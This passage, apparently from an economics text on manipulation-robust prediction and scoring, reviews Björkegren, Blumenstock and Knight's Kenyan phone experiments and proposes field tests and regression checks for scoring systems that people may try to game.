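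Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that revealing the formula worsened the performance of the ordinary rules by 23 per cent and that of the robust rules by 9.3 per cent. Switching to the robust rules therefore removed 59 per cent of this loss. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the plausible range is from about a fifth of the loss to nearly all of it.

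These numbers should be read with caution, partly because phone use was a poor guide to some of the targets. In the 2020 version, twelve phone behaviours explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores, but 76 per cent of the variation in overall phone activity. Each challenge also lasted only a week, and people who faced the same formula for years might find easier ways to beat it. To allow for this, the researchers held focus groups to find the best tricks and discussed them with participants when they joined.

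The comparison is also weak evidence about the value of commitment itself. The ordinary rule is the naive one, fitted to data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate. In the one-feature example, a receiver who anticipates manipulation but commits to nothing gets about 96 per cent of the improvement that the best binding rule offers over the naive one. The Kenyan rules were binding, since the app paid according to the formula, but no group faced a receiver who was free to revise it.

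### A direct test of the score

None of these experiments compares how well receivers decide when some see every feature and others see only a score. Casella and colleagues varied the channel between the players, and Björkegren and colleagues varied the formula. Testing the central claim about scoring requires an experiment that keeps the features the same and changes only the receiver's freedom.

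The Kenyan app could host a field experiment. Researchers would already know each participant's income from the intake survey. They would randomly assign participants to three groups and tell them how their group works.

| Group | What the paying side may revise each week | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every weight, using last week's data | Full disclosure |
| 2 | Only how strongly payments react to a score with fixed weights | Scoring |
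| 3 | Nothing | Binding rule |

A program that re-runs a regression could play the receivers, which would isolate the senders' response. Replacing the program with people who earn more for accurate payments would also test whether receivers obey. The first group should start from the predicted fixed point and revise its formula in small steps, because large jumps would exaggerate the score's advantage.

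The effect is small enough to be hard to detect. In the hiring example, the best score cut the loss by only about 4 per cent compared with full disclosure. If errors are roughly normal, a simple comparison of average squared errors would need about 20,000 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Asking the same senders what they would do under each rule would reduce this number considerably, because the natural errors cancel in the comparison.

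The meal with the waiter is a better first test because the predicted gap is large. Casella and colleagues' results are a reason not to have the waiter report "fight" after half of the quiche orders, since that rate leaves wimps indifferent between quiche and beer. At 40 per cent, a wimp gets 2.2 from quiche and 2 from beer, and the receiver's predicted score is 0.80, compared with 0.67 if he sees the order himself. About 170 independent decisions in each group would be enough to detect that difference, but decisions in the same session influence each other, so the experiment would need more.

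The experimenter should compare the groups with each other rather than with the theoretical 0.67. In the direct talks between rivals, about three in ten weak players admitted they were weak, and if some wimps order quiche out of habit, a receiver who sees the order will do better than the equilibrium predicts. A fourth group, in which senders know that the receiver can pay a small fee to see the order, would test whether an intermediary still works when the receiver can easily get around it.

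### Checks on a working system

A designer who already uses a score can test the obedience condition with one regression. He regresses past senders' true quality, observed later, on the scores they received, and checks whether the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope above 1 means that receivers have reason to react more strongly than the score recommends, and a slope below 1 that they should discount it. In the hiring example, publishing the binding rule's weights as a score produced a slope of 1.08. Reliably distinguishing that slope from 1 takes about 700 applicants.

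The test is weaker when the outcome is missing for some senders. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from borrowers he has funded. If he chose them by the score alone, the slope is still right as long as the relationship is a straight line. If he also used other evidence, the regression will be misleading. He can fix this by approving a small random sample of the applicants he would otherwise reject.

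Passing the test doesn't show that the weights are good, because the score at the fixed point and a score that uses only the quiz also pass.

In a second regression, adding the raw features next to the score will usually improve the prediction. In the hiring example, it would lower the loss from 0.329 to 0.309. A good score should leave room for this improvement, because it deliberately underweights whatever is easiest to distort. An analyst who "corrects" the weights on this evidence has started the retraining that leads back to full disclosure.

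The regression that can reveal a fault regresses the receiver's decision on the score and the features. Once it controls for the score, the features should have no effect on his decision. In the hiring example, the coefficient on the assignment would be about 0.18 if the employer secretly read it. Any feature coefficient clearly different from zero means that features are reaching the receiver, through a leak or through the senders themselves.

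To see whether the weights are still right, the designer needs to know how hard each feature is to distort now. The Kenyan method can be used on a system that is already running, if the designer can vary the weights or rewards slightly at random across senders. It doesn't require following people over time. When Björkegren and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen incentive week per person, their estimates of how hard each behaviour was to distort had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data, though the estimates from any single draw of weeks were much noisier.

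A survey is a cheaper but less accurate way to estimate how costly behaviours are to fake. In the survey reported in the appendix, respondents said how they would react to hypothetical payments. Their answers implied costs between about 3.8 and 5.9 for behaviours whose measured costs ran from 0.035 to 3.47, so the survey badly overstated how hard texting is to fake. Even so, a rule for predicting income built on the survey would have been much better than the ordinary one. According to the researchers' model, revealing the formula would raise the typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 under the ordinary rule, from $3.58 to $3.64 under the survey-based rule, and hardly at all under the rule with measured costs. All three rules predicted intelligence about equally badly.

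A rough estimate of the costs is also a decent starting point for retraining. In a simulation in the 2020 paper, the ordinary rule had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded to it, and the robust rule's was 1.9. A robust rule that took every cost to be twice its true value and ignored links between behaviours had an error of 10.8. Two rounds of retraining reduced this to 2.5, whereas two rounds starting from the ordinary rule left an error of 8.4.

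Finally, the designer should work out what happens if some senders don't behave as planned. The waiter's rule still works well. If 40 per cent of wimps order beer anyway, and the waiter reports "fight" after half of the quiche orders, 74 per cent of the diners he reports as "don't fight" are still strong, and the receiver still does best to follow the report. The platform that labels some products "could be either" has no margin for error. Exactly one in three of those products is for specialists, so if even a few sellers of specialist products report that their products are ordinary, the specialist stops buying.
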